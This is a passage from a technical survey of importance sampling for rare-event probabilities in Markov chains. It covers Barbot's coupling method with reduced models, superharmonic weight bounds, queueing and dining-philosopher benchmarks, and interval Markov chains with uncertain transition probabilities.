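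- **First service.** The totals don't change. If m₁ is smaller than n₁, the upper copy's first queue loses at most one customer and stays at least as long as the lower copy's. If m₁ = n₁, then m₂ ≤ n₂. Whenever the upper copy can pass a customer on, its first queue is not empty and its second holds fewer than R. The same is then true of the lower copy, so both first queues lose one.
- **Second service.** The first queues don't change. If the lower total is smaller, the upper total loses at most one and stays at least as large. If the totals are equal, then m₂ ≥ n₂ because m₁ ≤ n₁. Whenever the upper copy's second queue has a customer to lose, so does the lower copy's, and both totals fall by one. (Barbot prints the comparison of m₂ and n₂ the wrong way round in this case, but his conclusion stands.)

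If the lower total reaches N, the upper total has reached it too, and if the upper copy empties, the lower one has also emptied. The rejecting state counts as below every other state and the target as above every other state, so the order still holds after one copy has finished. The order is therefore a coupling relation, and the one-step inequality holds for every N, every R of at least 1 and every choice of the three probabilities.

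The one-step inequality is an equality wherever the second queue holds at most R customers, so a simulated run can enter the rejecting state only while the second queue holds more than R. A larger R therefore brings M closer to p, but also makes the reduced model larger. For example, with N = 3, R = 1, λ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.45, solving both chains by hand gives p ≈ 0.106 and M ≈ 0.115, so 92% of simulated runs reach the target.

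For this same system, swapping the arrival rate with a service rate gave unbounded weights. The cycle (1,0)→(2,0)→(1,1)→(1,0) multiplied the weight by about 2.7 under that proposal but leaves it unchanged here.

### Deadlines and runs that never end

Some questions have a deadline, such as whether a system fails within u steps. Failure may be certain in the long run and still be very unlikely by the deadline, so values of μ• computed without the deadline would be useless. Barbot adds the number of remaining steps to the state. Write μ•ᵥ(x) for the probability that the reduced model reaches its target from x within v steps. With v steps left, the proposal is

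P′(s,t) = P(s,t) · μ•ᵥ₋₁(f(t))/μ•ᵥ(f(s)),

and every hit has weight μ•ᵤ(f(s₀)). The coupling proof carries over because the two copies move at the same time, so the upper one also reaches the target no later than the lower one. The solver now has to produce a table for every number of remaining steps.

In infinite models a run may never finish. For example, suppose a walk moves one step towards the target with probability 1/4 and one step away with probability 3/4, with no rejecting state. From distance d, it reaches the target with probability 3⁻ᵈ and otherwise drifts away forever, so plain simulation could never record such a run as a failure. One published remedy stops the simulation at each step with a small fixed probability c. Barbot and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this is a form of importance sampling with unbounded weights, so its intervals carry no guarantee. A run that reaches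 the target after n steps has weight 1/(1 − c)ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases.

Their own solution combines the infinite chain with an auxiliary chain they call an abstraction. The resulting proposal ends with probability 1 and gives a valid confidence interval. For the drifting walk, using 3⁻ᵈ as the value at distance d in the formula swaps the two probabilities. Every simulated run then reaches the target, and a run that starts at distance d has weight 3⁻ᵈ. This works because, as in the earlier argument about unfinished paths, runs that drift away pass through states whose value tends to 0, and the proposal makes such paths correspondingly rare.

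### Superharmonic functions

The cancellation proof uses only two facts about μ•(f(s)), namely the one-step inequality and the value at the target. It does not matter that the numbers come from a smaller chain. Call a non-negative function v of the state superharmonic if

Σ P(s,t) · v(t) ≤ v(s)

for every state s. Suppose also that v is at least 1 at the target. We can set v to 0 at the rejecting state, since lowering it there cannot break the inequality. Then the proposal P′(s,t) = P(s,t)·v(t)/v(s), with the leftover probability going to the rejecting state, gives every hit the weight

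W = v(s₀)/v(s₊) ≤ v(s₀).

So if a superharmonic function v is at least 1 on the target, its value at the start, v(s₀), is an upper bound on the weight. Barbot and colleagues treat the case v(s) = μ•(f(s)), and the general statement is derived from their proof. In *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks*, Blanchet and Glynn (2008) use the normalised variant and prove a related bound on the second moment. In its simplest case, if v is superharmonic and at least κ on the target, then E(W²) is at most v(s₀)²/κ². The same telescoping product shows that each weight is at most v(s₀)/κ.

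Several earlier bounds are special cases of this principle. The constant function v = 1 is superharmonic and gives plain simulation with M = 1. The exact probability μ gives the zero-variance proposal, also called Doob's h-transform. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) derives it for processes in continuous time. For the three-unit machine, v(1) = 1/9, v(2) = 1/3 and v(3) = 1 give the proposal that swaps breakage and repair, with M = 1/9. Siegmund's bound for random walks comes from v(x) = e^(θ(x − b)), where x is the current height and b is the target level. This function is superharmonic exactly when the mean of e^(θX) over a nominal step X is at most 1, and its value at height 0 is e^(−θb).

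Blanchet and Glynn's full proposition also covers functions that are not quite superharmonic. Besides v, the analyst supplies a correction function k that is at least 1 on the target and at least some positive constant c everywhere, and checks that

[Σ P(s,t)·v(t)] · [Σ P(s,t)·v(t)·k(t)] ≤ k(s)·v(s)²

in every state before the target. The second moment is then at most k(s₀)·v(s₀)²/(c·κ²), although single weights may have no bound. Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a guaranteed interval if the analyst knows all the constants. They developed the technique for random walks with heavy upper tails, where exponential tilting is impossible. They build v from an approximation to p that becomes exact as the target level rises, and show that its one-step mean exceeds v by very little.

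Researchers in program verification look for the same functions for a different purpose. *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues, 2018) uses non-negative supermartingales, which for a Markov chain are superharmonic functions, to prove upper bounds on the probability that a program reaches a bad state. The paper justifies this with a fixed-point theorem, which implies that μ is the smallest non-negative function that satisfies the one-step inequality and is at least 1 on the target. Every such function v therefore satisfies p ≤ v(s₀), and importance sampling can then estimate the ratio p/v(s₀). The paper also automates the search by fixing the form of the function and having a program find the coefficients.

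Finding some superharmonic function can be easy, but finding one whose value at the start is close to p is much harder. For the two queues with λ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.45, let

v(n₁, n₂) = 2.75^n₁ · 1.68^(n₂ − N)

before the run ends. An arrival multiplies v by 2.75, a first service by 1.68/2.75 and a second service by 1/1.68. When both queues have customers, the average factor is

0.1 × 2.75 + 0.45 × 1.68/2.75 + 0.45/1.68 ≈ 0.82.

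When the first queue is empty, it is about 0.993, and when the second is empty, it is 0.9999, so v is superharmonic. It is also at least 1 whenever n₁ + n₂ = N. This calculation gives a valid weight bound of 2.75/1.68^N for every N, without a solver or a coupling. For N = 50, the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too large to be useful because p is 3.8 × 10⁻³¹, about 4 × 10¹⁹ times smaller.

Better formulas combine several functions. The sum of two superharmonic functions is superharmonic, and so is the function that takes the smaller of their values at each state. *Hitting probabilities of constrained random walks representing tandem networks* (2021) starts with functions that each violate the one-step inequality on only one boundary of the state space, and adds multiples of other functions to correct this. The result applies to a process related to queues in series, so an analyst would still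 have to check the inequality for the queues themselves. A reduced model avoids the search for a formula because the solver computes a suitable function numerically.

Every proposal defined by a transition table obtains its weight bound from a superharmonic function, whether or not the analyst had one in mind. This too is a derivation. Let v(s) be the least upper bound on the weights of runs that start in s, with v = 1 at the target and 0 at the rejecting state, and suppose it is finite. A run that moves first from s to t can have a weight arbitrarily close to v(t)·P(s,t)/P′(s,t), so this number is at most v(s). Multiplying by P′(s,t) and adding over all t gives

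Σ P(s,t)·v(t) ≤ v(s) · Σ P′(s,t) = v(s).

Some proposals also depend on the past. For example, the balanced likelihood ratio method keeps a list of factors from earlier failures. The argument still applies if the state includes that list.

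## How well does the coupling method work, and where does it fail?

Barbot and colleagues tested the method in 2012 on four problems, three of them about two queues in series. They built it into COSMOS, a free program for statistical model checking. COSMOS reads a stochastic Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places at random times, and turns it into a simulator. Another program, PRISM, solves the reduced model and supplies the table of μ•. They also compared the method with PRISM, which can solve the nominal model exactly or run plain simulations of it. The computer had 48 GB of memory.

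### Queues that overflow

The first problem is the one used above to explain coupling. Here p is the probability that the total number of customers reaches N before both queues are empty, and the reduced model lets at most R customers into the second queue. With N = 50, an arrival probability of 0.1 and two service probabilities of 0.45, p is 3.8 × 10⁻³¹. Barbot and colleagues set R to 4 and simulated 20,000 runs, which gave an interval 9.63 × 10⁻³³ wide, or 2.5% of p. A width this small implies that M was less than twice p.

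They then raised the arrival probability to 0.32 and lowered the service probabilities to 0.34, so that the probabilities for larger values of N would still be large enough to be worth computing. They also had to increase R, from 30 at N = 100 to 150 at N = 5,000, to keep M close to p. The last column gives the total time for solving the reduced model and running the simulation.

| N | Exact p | Time for exact solution | Estimate | Interval width | Time for coupling method |
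|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01177 | 1.6 s | 0.01156 | 0.00086 | 1 + 36 s |
| 500 | 2.06 × 10⁻¹² | 126 s | 2.075 × 10⁻¹² | 1.72 × 10⁻¹³ | 23 + 145 s |
| 1,000 | 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵ | 860 s | 2.906 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.52 × 10⁻²⁶ | 113 + 263 s |
| 5,000 | – | over 12 hours | 7.10 × 10⁻¹³⁰ | 1.21 × 10⁻¹³⁰ | 3,061 + 1,099 s |

The last row has no exact value, but we can extrapolate one. The exact values for N = 500 and N = 1,000 are proportional to N·(16/17)^N to within 2%, where 16/17 is the ratio of the arrival probability to a service probability. Scaling the N = 1,000 value by this formula gives 6.9 × 10⁻¹³⁰ for N = 5,000, which lies inside the interval.

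Barbot and colleagues estimate that plain simulation would have taken 10¹²⁰ times as long. They did not run it, but calculated how many runs it would need, roughly 10¹³² for the precision in the last row, and converted that number into computing time. Any method that works on such an event would beat plain simulation by a similar factor, so comparing the coupling method with the exact solver is more informative. The solver was faster up to N = 500. At N = 5,000, the coupling method took about 70 minutes, and Barbot and colleagues stopped waiting for the solver after 12 hours.

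The advantage is clearer with more queues. In his thesis, Barbot limits every queue except the first to R = 3 customers, keeps N at 50 and simulates 100,000 runs. With eight queues, the nominal model has 1.9 billion states. PRISM took 21 hours and 37 GB to solve it, while the coupling method took 28 minutes and about 0.2 GB. From nine queues on, PRISM ran out of memory. With eleven queues and 418 billion states, the coupling method gave a 99% interval from 5.231 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 5.256 × 10⁻⁴¹. The bound M was 5.70 × 10⁻⁴¹, so 92% of the runs hit the target.

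That last experiment took more than three days. The reduced model had 38 million states, and each additional queue makes it nearly four times as large. From eight queues on, simulation time rose even faster, by a factor of five or six per queue. The method therefore postpones the exponential growth in the number of states but doesn't remove it.

Barbot also compared the method with two other proposals for queues. One swaps the arrival rate with the slowest service rate, and the other is an asymptotically efficient proposal by Dupuis, Sezer and Wang. With nine queues and overflow at 30 customers, the exact value is 2.154 × 10⁻²³. The coupling method's interval was 2.13 to 2.15 × 10⁻²³, and Dupuis, Sezer and Wang's was 1.38 to 2.58 × 10⁻²³. Swapping the rates gave an estimate of 3.8 × 10⁻³⁰, more than five million times too low. Over nine such comparisons, Barbot reports that his intervals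 are 5 to 70 times narrower than those of Dupuis and colleagues and that all of them contain the exact value. In two cases, including the one above, the exact value is too close to an end of the interval to tell from the rounded figures whether it is inside.

The variant that normalises the probabilities did worse in these tests because Barbot used Hoeffding's formula for it. With eleven queues, its interval was 0.055 × 10⁻⁴¹ wide, while the binomial interval was 0.025 × 10⁻⁴¹ wide. (His Hoeffding widths also match a confidence level of 98%, while the binomial ones match 99%.) But the normalised weights barely varied, and the normal approximation gave a width of only 0.004 × 10⁻⁴¹. From that spread, we can calculate that Maurer and Pontil's formula would give a guaranteed interval about 0.007 × 10⁻⁴¹ wide at the 99% level, which is shorter than the binomial interval.

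### Walkers that hold each other back

The second problem in the 2012 paper models a group of processes that each try to finish a job. Each process is a walker on a line of 15 positions, starting at position 7. It moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, unless it shares a position with the next-numbered walker, in which case it can only move down. A walker that reaches position 1 has finished its job, and one that reaches position 15 has given up. The target event is that a majority of the walkers give up.

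The reduced model drops the rule about shared positions. The walkers then move independently, which makes giving up more likely. Only the number of walkers at each position matters, which for eleven walkers cuts about 8 × 10¹² states to 4.5 million. After 321,000 runs, the estimate was 7.90 × 10⁻¹⁸ with an interval width of 7.89 × 10⁻¹⁹. Solving the reduced model took 4 minutes, and the simulation took almost 19 hours. PRISM could solve the nominal model exactly for up to seven walkers, and those values lie inside the intervals.

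We can calculate M for this example by hand. A single independent walker gives up with probability 0.00113, so the probability that at least six out of eleven do is about

462 × 0.00113⁶ ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁶,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six walkers from eleven. This is 122 times the estimate, so only one run in 122 hits the target. The 321,000 runs should therefore contain about 2,600 hits, which give a 99% interval with a width of 10% of the estimate, as printed. For five walkers, M is only about eight times p. The walkers obstruct one another more as their number grows, and the reduced model ignores this. It also means that the analyst doesn't need a solver here, because the chance that a majority of independent walkers give up follows from the single-walker probabilities in every state.

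These intervals lack a strict guarantee, because Barbot and colleagues stopped each simulation once the interval's width fell to a tenth of the estimate instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. With thousands of hits, the effect is probably small. A betting interval would have remained valid under this stopping rule.

### An infinite model, checked by hand

In the third problem, an overflow occurs when the second of two queues reaches N customers before it empties. The first queue can grow without limit, so the nominal model has infinitely many states and a solver cannot list them all. The reduced model tracks the first queue only up to R customers and assumes that it never runs out once it reaches R. The second queue then receives more customers than it really would, which makes an overflow more likely.

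For N = 25 and R = 12, the reduced model has 338 states and gives M = 1.16 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate from 5,000 runs was 1.48 × 10⁻⁶, with an interval width of 2.83 × 10⁻⁷. Since every hit has weight M, the number of hits was

5,000 × (1.48 × 10⁻⁶)/(1.16 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 638.

The fraction of hits is thus 0.1276, with a standard error of 0.0047. A 99% interval is 2 × 2.576 standard errors wide, and multiplying by M gives a width of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the printed one. A 95% interval would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ wide.

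The width in the row for N = 500 is a misprint. It is listed as 8.05 × 10⁻³², beside an estimate of 6.63 × 10⁻⁹¹, but no sensible interval can be wider than M, which is 1.03 × 10⁻⁹⁰ in that row. Barbot's thesis gives the width as 8.05 × 10⁻⁹², though even that would fit 1,000 runs better than the 2,000 listed.

The reduced model worked less well at N = 1,000. Barbot and colleagues had found in small cases that M stays within ten times p if R is at least 0.74·N. They therefore used R = 740, but M was about 80 times the estimate. Only about 37 of the 3,000 runs hit the target, and the interval was as wide as the estimate. The interval is still valid, because a poor choice of R makes the result less precise without affecting the guarantee. The solver spent almost seven hours on the reduced model and the simulation took three minutes, so running many more simulations would have narrowed the interval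 for little extra time.

### Deadlines and continuous time

For questions with a deadline, the method uses a separate table of μ• for each number of remaining steps. The solver computes these tables backwards from the deadline, but a simulated run uses them in the opposite order. Storing all u tables, where u is the number of steps allowed, is the obvious solution but can use up the memory.

*Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, by Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny, gives two alternatives to storing all u tables. The first stores roughly every √u-th table and recomputes the ones in between when the simulation reaches them. This roughly doubles the numerical work but needs space for only about 2√u tables. When u is 10,000, that is 200 tables instead of 10,000. The second stores only about log₂ u tables and recomputes more often. COSMOS advances a large batch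 of runs together, one step at a time, so that they can share the recomputed tables.

Barbot's relaxed matching condition, which allows the two models to have different transition probabilities, seems at first not to work with deadlines. He writes that it cannot be adapted to discrete time, because his proof adds self-loops, and every loop uses up a step. But the algebraic proof given earlier needs no loops. With v steps left, and with a and a• again denoting the probabilities of a matched pair of transitions,

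Σ a·μ•ᵥ₋₁(x) = μ•ᵥ(f(s)) + Σ (a − a•)·(μ•ᵥ₋₁(x) − μ•ᵥ₋₁(f(s))).

Suppose the reduced model favours only transitions to states that are at least as close to failure, whatever the number of remaining steps. Then no term in the last sum is positive, and the one-step inequality holds. A coupling can establish this ordering for every number of remaining steps at once.

In continuous time, the chain waits for a random, exponentially distributed time in each state, and the question is whether it reaches the target within τ time units. Barbot and colleagues reduce this to a set of questions about steps by uniformization. They choose a rate λ at least as high as the total rate out of any state and add dummy steps in which nothing changes, so that steps occur at rate λ everywhere. The number of steps in τ time units then has a Poisson distribution with mean λτ, whatever path the chain takes. Writing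 μₙ for the probability of reaching the target within n steps, we get

probability of reaching the target by time τ = Σ e^(−λτ)·(λτ)ⁿ/n! · μₙ,

where the sum runs over all n. The coupling method gives an interval for each μₙ, and adding the intervals with the Poisson weights gives one for the whole sum.

The example is an overflow of 50 customers within 100 time units in a system of two queues, with an arrival rate of 0.25 and service rates of 0.375 each. The rates add up to 1, so the system makes 100 steps on average. Overflow takes at least about 50 steps, and the sum is cut off at 206 steps, beyond which the Poisson weights add up to at most 10⁻¹⁰. The neglected part is therefore at most 10⁻¹⁰ times the probability of an overflow with no deadline, which is estimated separately as 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. The product is negligible compared with the final estimate of 1.993 × 10⁻¹³.

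The final interval can miss the true value only if one of the separate intervals does. Barbot and colleagues count 156 of them for the different numbers of steps, each with an error probability of 10⁻⁶, and one more with an error probability of 0.001 for the case without a deadline. The total error probability is therefore at most

156 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 = 0.001156,

which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.88%. This argument does not require the intervals to be independent. The resulting interval is 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide and contains the exact value of 1.996 × 10⁻¹³.

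Adding up the intervals is wasteful, because it allows for all 156 estimates being wrong in the same direction. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the number of steps at random before each run. Let cₙ be the Poisson weight of n steps and let

S = Σ cₙ·μ•ₙ(f(s₀)),

summed over the numbers of steps between the two cut-offs. Choose n with probability cₙ·μ•ₙ(f(s₀))/S, simulate a run with a limit of n steps, and divide its weight by that probability after multiplying it by cₙ. A hit now has weight S whatever n was, so a single scaled Clopper-Pearson interval covers the whole sum. In the example above, Barbot and colleagues used 1,000 runs for each number of steps, 156,000 in total. If S is at most twice the target probability, this many runs would give a half-width of about 0.8% at the 99.9% level, compared with the 4.3% they obtained.

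With up to four queues, PRISM's exact solution was faster than the coupling method. With five queues, PRISM needed 88 minutes and 8.4 GB, while the coupling method needed about 9 minutes and at most 0.44 GB. The largest test had eight queues and 4.5 × 10¹³ states. Storing all the tables exceeded the memory, but both alternatives to storing them all finished in about three days. Their estimate was 1.051 × 10⁻⁹, with an interval width of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

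### When the reduced model is too crude

Barbot suggests that M should exceed p by no more than about three orders of magnitude, since otherwise hits remain rare. For the fourth problem of 2012, he and his colleagues found no reduced model that met this requirement and was small enough to solve. In that problem, the second queue must reach N customers before the first one does. Their reduced model never lets the second queue fall below R customers, so that queue starts every attempt with an advantage of R. Even when R was small compared with N, M was far above p. A small R also hardly reduces the number of states, because the second queue can still take N − R + 1 lengths instead of N + 1.

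The reduced model treats an empty second queue the same as one with R customers, although one is closer to the target than the other. Barbot's earlier example with states A and B is an extreme case, where merging a state that almost always fails with one that almost never does pushes M close to 1.

In both examples, the guarantee still holds, but the interval is too wide to be useful. The problem is worse if the reduced model violates the one-step inequality. Barbot's last benchmark is the dining philosophers, a standard problem about processes that share resources. The philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each takes the right fork, then the left, eats, and puts both back. If all of them hold their right forks at the same time, nobody can continue, which is called a deadlock. The target event is a deadlock before the group has eaten a certain number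 of meals.

In Barbot's reduced model, only the number of philosophers in each stage matters, and he describes it as more prone to getting stuck than the original. His own figures show the opposite:

| Philosophers | Exact p | Reduced model's probability | Estimate from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.590 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.950 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.604 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 2.358 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.853 × 10⁻¹² | 6.006 × 10⁻¹² |
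| 15 | 3.402 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.979 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.868 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The reduced model's probability is below p, which would be impossible if the one-step inequality held everywhere. The weights therefore have no proved upper bound, and the estimate for 15 philosophers is about 580 times too low. With ten philosophers, Barbot observed a single run of weight 10⁻⁶ that contributed more to the average than 5,000 runs of weight 2 × 10⁻¹². He did not claim a guarantee for this example, but it shows that intuition about a reduced model can easily be wrong. As a quick check before attempting a proof, the analyst can solve both models exactly for a few small sizes and reject the reduced model if its probability is below p in any of them.

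### Who constructs the reduced model and the proof?

Reijsbergen and colleagues object that the 2012 method "required rather complicated and model-dependent proofs". The experiments support this. Two queues in series needed a different reduced model for each of three questions, and for one of them the search failed. An analyst who changes the question may therefore have to start again, even if the system stays the same. Reijsbergen and colleagues propose pairing each repair with an earlier failure instead, but the enlarged database system showed that this approach also has limits.

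Another objection concerns model size. In *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) say that proposals that adjust every transition probability separately are the most precise but are infeasible for large models. Their own method gives each type of event one multiplier, the same in every state, and tunes the multipliers by repeated simulation. This needs very little memory and no reduced model, but it does not guarantee an upper limit on the weights. For two queues in series, for example, swapping an arrival rate with a service rate is a proposal of this type, and its weights are unbounded.

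The objection applies only partly to the coupling method, because only the reduced model has to fit in memory, though a solver must still handle that model. Jégourel and colleagues put the usual limit for exhaustive methods at about 10⁸ states and remark that real systems can have tens of orders of magnitude more states than the universe has protons (about 10⁸⁰). The largest finite system in the coupling experiments had 4.5 × 10¹³ states.

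Barbot's thesis answers the objection about proofs for one class of systems, where a fixed recipe gives the reduced model. Each system in this class has a fixed number of components that all move along the same line of local states. Some events move a component forward and others move it back. The components may have different rates and may have to wait for each other at certain points. The target is for all of them to reach the end of the line.

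The recipe makes the components identical. For each forward event it takes the highest rate found in any rearrangement of the components, and for each backward event the lowest. Every component then moves forward at least as readily as before. Since the components no longer differ, the reduced model can merge all states that are the same apart from the components' numbering. Barbot proves the coupling once for the whole class, provided that the line of local states meets three conditions:

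- When the same event happens to two components, the one behind does not end up in front.
- A component that could overtake another by a forward event has a rate for that event no higher than the component ahead. For backward events the rule is reversed.
- When some components advance, the forward events of the others do not become slower and their backward events do not become faster.

The line has few local states, so a computer can check the conditions case by case, however many components there are.

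Barbot's example is a group of databases that must agree on a change. Half of them receive change requests at rate 1 and half at rate 0.5, and the recipe gives all of them the higher rate. With 200 databases, this reduces the number of states from 53 million to 60,900. He then estimated the probability that the group completes a change within three time units. A simulation of 300,000 runs took two hours and gave a 99% interval from 3.09 × 10⁻³⁸ to 1.17 × 10⁻³⁷. The upper end is almost four times the lower, which is close enough to establish the order of magnitude.

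In 2014 no tool carried out all the steps, although Barbot saw no theoretical obstacle to building one. The class is also narrow. The third condition excludes systems in which one component's progress delays another, as when they compete for the same resource. Systems whose components appear and disappear were left for future work. A queue is such a system if each customer is a component, so Barbot's main benchmark still needs its own proof.

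The thesis also includes a biology case study, which Barbot carried out with Haddad, Picaronny and Monika Heiner. They studied a signalling cascade, a chain of reactions that passes a signal from a cell's surface to its nucleus. The enzyme produced at each level speeds up the reactions at the next. They asked three families of questions, including how high the final signal peaks and how the signal travels from level to level. The model soon became too large for a numerical solver, and different questions again needed different reduced models.

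This study also led to a better way of constructing the final interval in continuous time. A run simulated with a limit of n steps also shows whether the system reached the target within any shorter limit, so it can count towards those estimates too. Its weight is the same in all of them, which keeps the binomial interval valid. In most models the gain is limited, because runs under a proposal designed for n steps rarely reach the target much earlier. The cascade was a favourable case, in which the runs for the longest limit could be used for all the shorter ones.

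## What happens to the guarantee when the transition probabilities are uncertain?

A guaranteed interval covers sampling error, the chance difference between the average of the simulated weights and its expected value. It does not cover errors in the nominal model, such as the slightly wrong repair probability that made p about 760 times too low for the 28-unit machine. An analyst who can bound the error in the transition probabilities can widen the interval to account for it.

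### How errors in single steps accumulate

The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. Suppose every true transition probability is at most 1 + η times the modelled one. A run of T steps then has at most (1 + η)^T times its modelled probability. Adding up all runs that reach the target within T steps gives

true target probability ≤ (1 + η)^T · p.

With η = 0.01 and T = 500, the factor is about 145. A real system can reach this bound. Suppose an intruder must stay undetected for 500 steps, and the model uses a success probability of 0.95 per step when the true value is 0.9595. The modelled probability of staying undetected for all 500 steps is 7.3 × 10⁻¹², and the true probability is 1.05 × 10⁻⁹.

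The bound is often too pessimistic, because the probabilities out of a state add up to 1 and cannot all be too low. It is also useless without a deadline, since T is then unlimited. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves a bound that depends on the number of states instead. (This is not the Chatterjee who worked with Diaconis on sample sizes.)

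The proof uses a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell. Choose one outgoing transition for every state in which the run has not yet ended, and multiply their probabilities. The denominator of the formula is the sum of these products over all choices that contain no cycle. The numerator includes only those choices in which the chosen transitions lead from the initial state to the target. In the three-unit machine, three choices for states 1 and 2 have no cycle, with products 9/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Only the last leads from state 1 to failure, so

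p = (1/16) ÷ (13/16) = 1/13.

If there are m such states, every product has m factors. If the true and modelled probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1 + η in either direction, the numerator and denominator each change by a factor of at most (1 + η)^m, so p changes by a factor of at most (1 + η)^(2m). Chatterjee states the result as a bound on the absolute difference, which is uninformative when p is tiny, but the same proof bounds the ratio.

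The 28-unit machine has 27 such states, so an η of 0.01 can change p by at most a factor of 1.71. Raising the breakage probability by 1%, from 0.25 to 0.2525, multiplies p by 1.42. For models with billions of states, the bound based on T is usually better.

Both bounds require that the model omits no possible transition. Chatterjee gives an example with two states. The model's chain stays in the first state forever, but the real chain moves to the second with probability ε > 0 at each step. The probability of ever reaching the second state is therefore 0 in the model and 1 in reality, however small ε is. A deadline limits this error but may not make it negligible. If the model omits a direct transition to failure that has probability 10⁻⁹ per step, a run of 500 steps fails that way with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

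Rare transitions cause a similar problem even when the model includes them. An absolute error of 0.0002 barely changes a probability of 0.5 but can triple a probability of 0.0001.

### Interval Markov chains

An interval Markov chain gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. It represents every ordinary Markov chain whose transition probabilities lie within these limits, so the target probability p also has a range. If the breakage probability in the machine lies between 0.2 and 0.3, p lies between 0.048 and 0.114 with three units. With 28 units, p lies between 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the upper limit is about 1.6 million times the lower one.

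The same limits on the transition probabilities can describe three kinds of uncertainty, which *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) distinguishes. The probabilities may be unknown but fixed, they may change from step to step, or they may depend on the entire history of the run. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) cites a proof that the lowest and highest probabilities of ever reaching the target are the same in the first two cases. With a deadline, they can differ between those cases because the most dangerous choice of transition probabilities may depend on how many steps remain.

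### Importance sampling over a range of models

The weight of a run contains the nominal probabilities, so an analyst who knows only their ranges cannot compute it. Jegourel, Wang and Sun (2019), in *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains*, treat the weight as a function of the unknown probabilities. They assume that these are fixed, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose a proposal that suits the chain in the middle of the ranges, and simulate N runs from it.
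2. For each run that hits the target, record how often it used each transition. If it moved from i to j a total of n(i,j) times, its weight under a chain A is the product of the factors [A(i,j)/P′(i,j)]^n(i,j).
3. Search the ranges for the chain that gives the lowest average weight and the chain that gives the highest. Both searches use the same runs.
4. Compute the normal-approximation interval for each of these two chains. Report the lower end of the interval for the lowest average and the upper end of the interval for the highest.

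The probabilities out of a state must add up to 1, so setting every transition to its own upper limit would overstate the highest average. The search therefore draws complete sets of probabilities at random, discards any that violate the limits, and keeps the best. It stops when 1,000 candidates in a row bring no improvement.

The result is meant to be a confidence interval for the real system, if that system lies within the ranges. Jegourel and colleagues support this with experiments but acknowledge that they have not established the method's full validity. The table shows their average 95% intervals from 10,000 runs and the intervals' coverage of the real system's probability over 100 repetitions.

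| Model | Ordinary importance sampling | Coverage | Interval over the range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state example | 1.494 × 10⁻⁵ (a single point) | 0% | 0.249 to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| Group repair, 125 states | 1.104 to 1.171 × 10⁻⁷ | 27% | 1.029 to 1.216 × 10⁻⁷ | 75% |
| Water treatment, 70 states | 0.012 to 0.017 | unknown | 0.007 to 0.022 | unknown |

In the four-state example, the system fails if a transition with probability 0.0001 is followed by one with probability 0.05. In the model, these probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.0498, so its failure probability is about three times too high. Ordinary importance sampling uses the zero-variance proposal for this incorrect model, so it returns the wrong value with a confidence interval of zero width.

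The group repair model has a single uncertain parameter, a failure rate. Its true value is 0.1, and using the estimate of 0.0995 lowers the target probability by about 5%. The new method gives an interval almost three times as wide as the ordinary one, but its coverage is still only 75%. Sampling error accounts for part of the shortfall. Ordinary importance sampling covered even the probability under the estimated model in only 80% of repetitions, which Jegourel and colleagues attribute to a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

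The random search is another weakness because it approaches the highest and lowest averages from inside the range, with no proof of how close it gets. In the group repair model, the average interval covered only 83% of the target probabilities that the range allows. In a larger repair model with 40,820 states, the failure-rate parameter could lie between 0.82 × 10⁻³ and 1.18 × 10⁻³, but the intervals contained the true probability only if the parameter lay between 0.88 × 10⁻³ and 1.12 × 10⁻³.

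The water treatment model comes from the operating logs of a test plant in Singapore. The experiments estimate the probability that the water level exceeds a threshold within 30 steps. The true value is unknown, so this case cannot be used to test coverage. However, ordinary intervals from independent experiments sometimes failed to overlap. Jegourel and colleagues recommend their method here because its wider intervals are more likely to contain the true value.

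### A guaranteed version

Two changes would give this method a guarantee. First, the analyst must be able to compute a valid upper limit U(A) from the simulated runs for every chain A in the range, which requires a proved weight bound for each A. The largest of these limits is at least as high as the one for the true chain, so it is valid too. Second, the analyst must prove that no chain in the range has a higher limit than the one reported, which a random search cannot do.

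In some models, the worst chain is obvious. The coupling argument with Barbot's relaxed matching condition proves that raising the machine's breakage probability in any state makes failure more likely. So the analyst can simulate the chain with the highest breakage probability to get the upper limit, and the chain with the lowest to get the lower limit. Both are ordinary Markov chains, so the earlier constructions apply to them.

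If the ranges come from data, they may be wrong. When the ranges contain the true chain with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and the simulation is valid at level 1 − δ₂, the final interval is valid at level 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. For example, 99.9% ranges and a 95% simulation interval give a level of 94.9%.

### Probabilities estimated from data

Learning a model can take far less data than observing the failure itself. Suppose the analyst knows that the 28-unit machine has the same breakage probability in every state and watches it for 30,000 steps. If a quarter of the steps are breakages, the 95% range for that probability is about 0.245 to 0.255. The target probability then lies between 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, within a factor of two of the nominal value. Observing a single failure by plain simulation would take trillions of runs.

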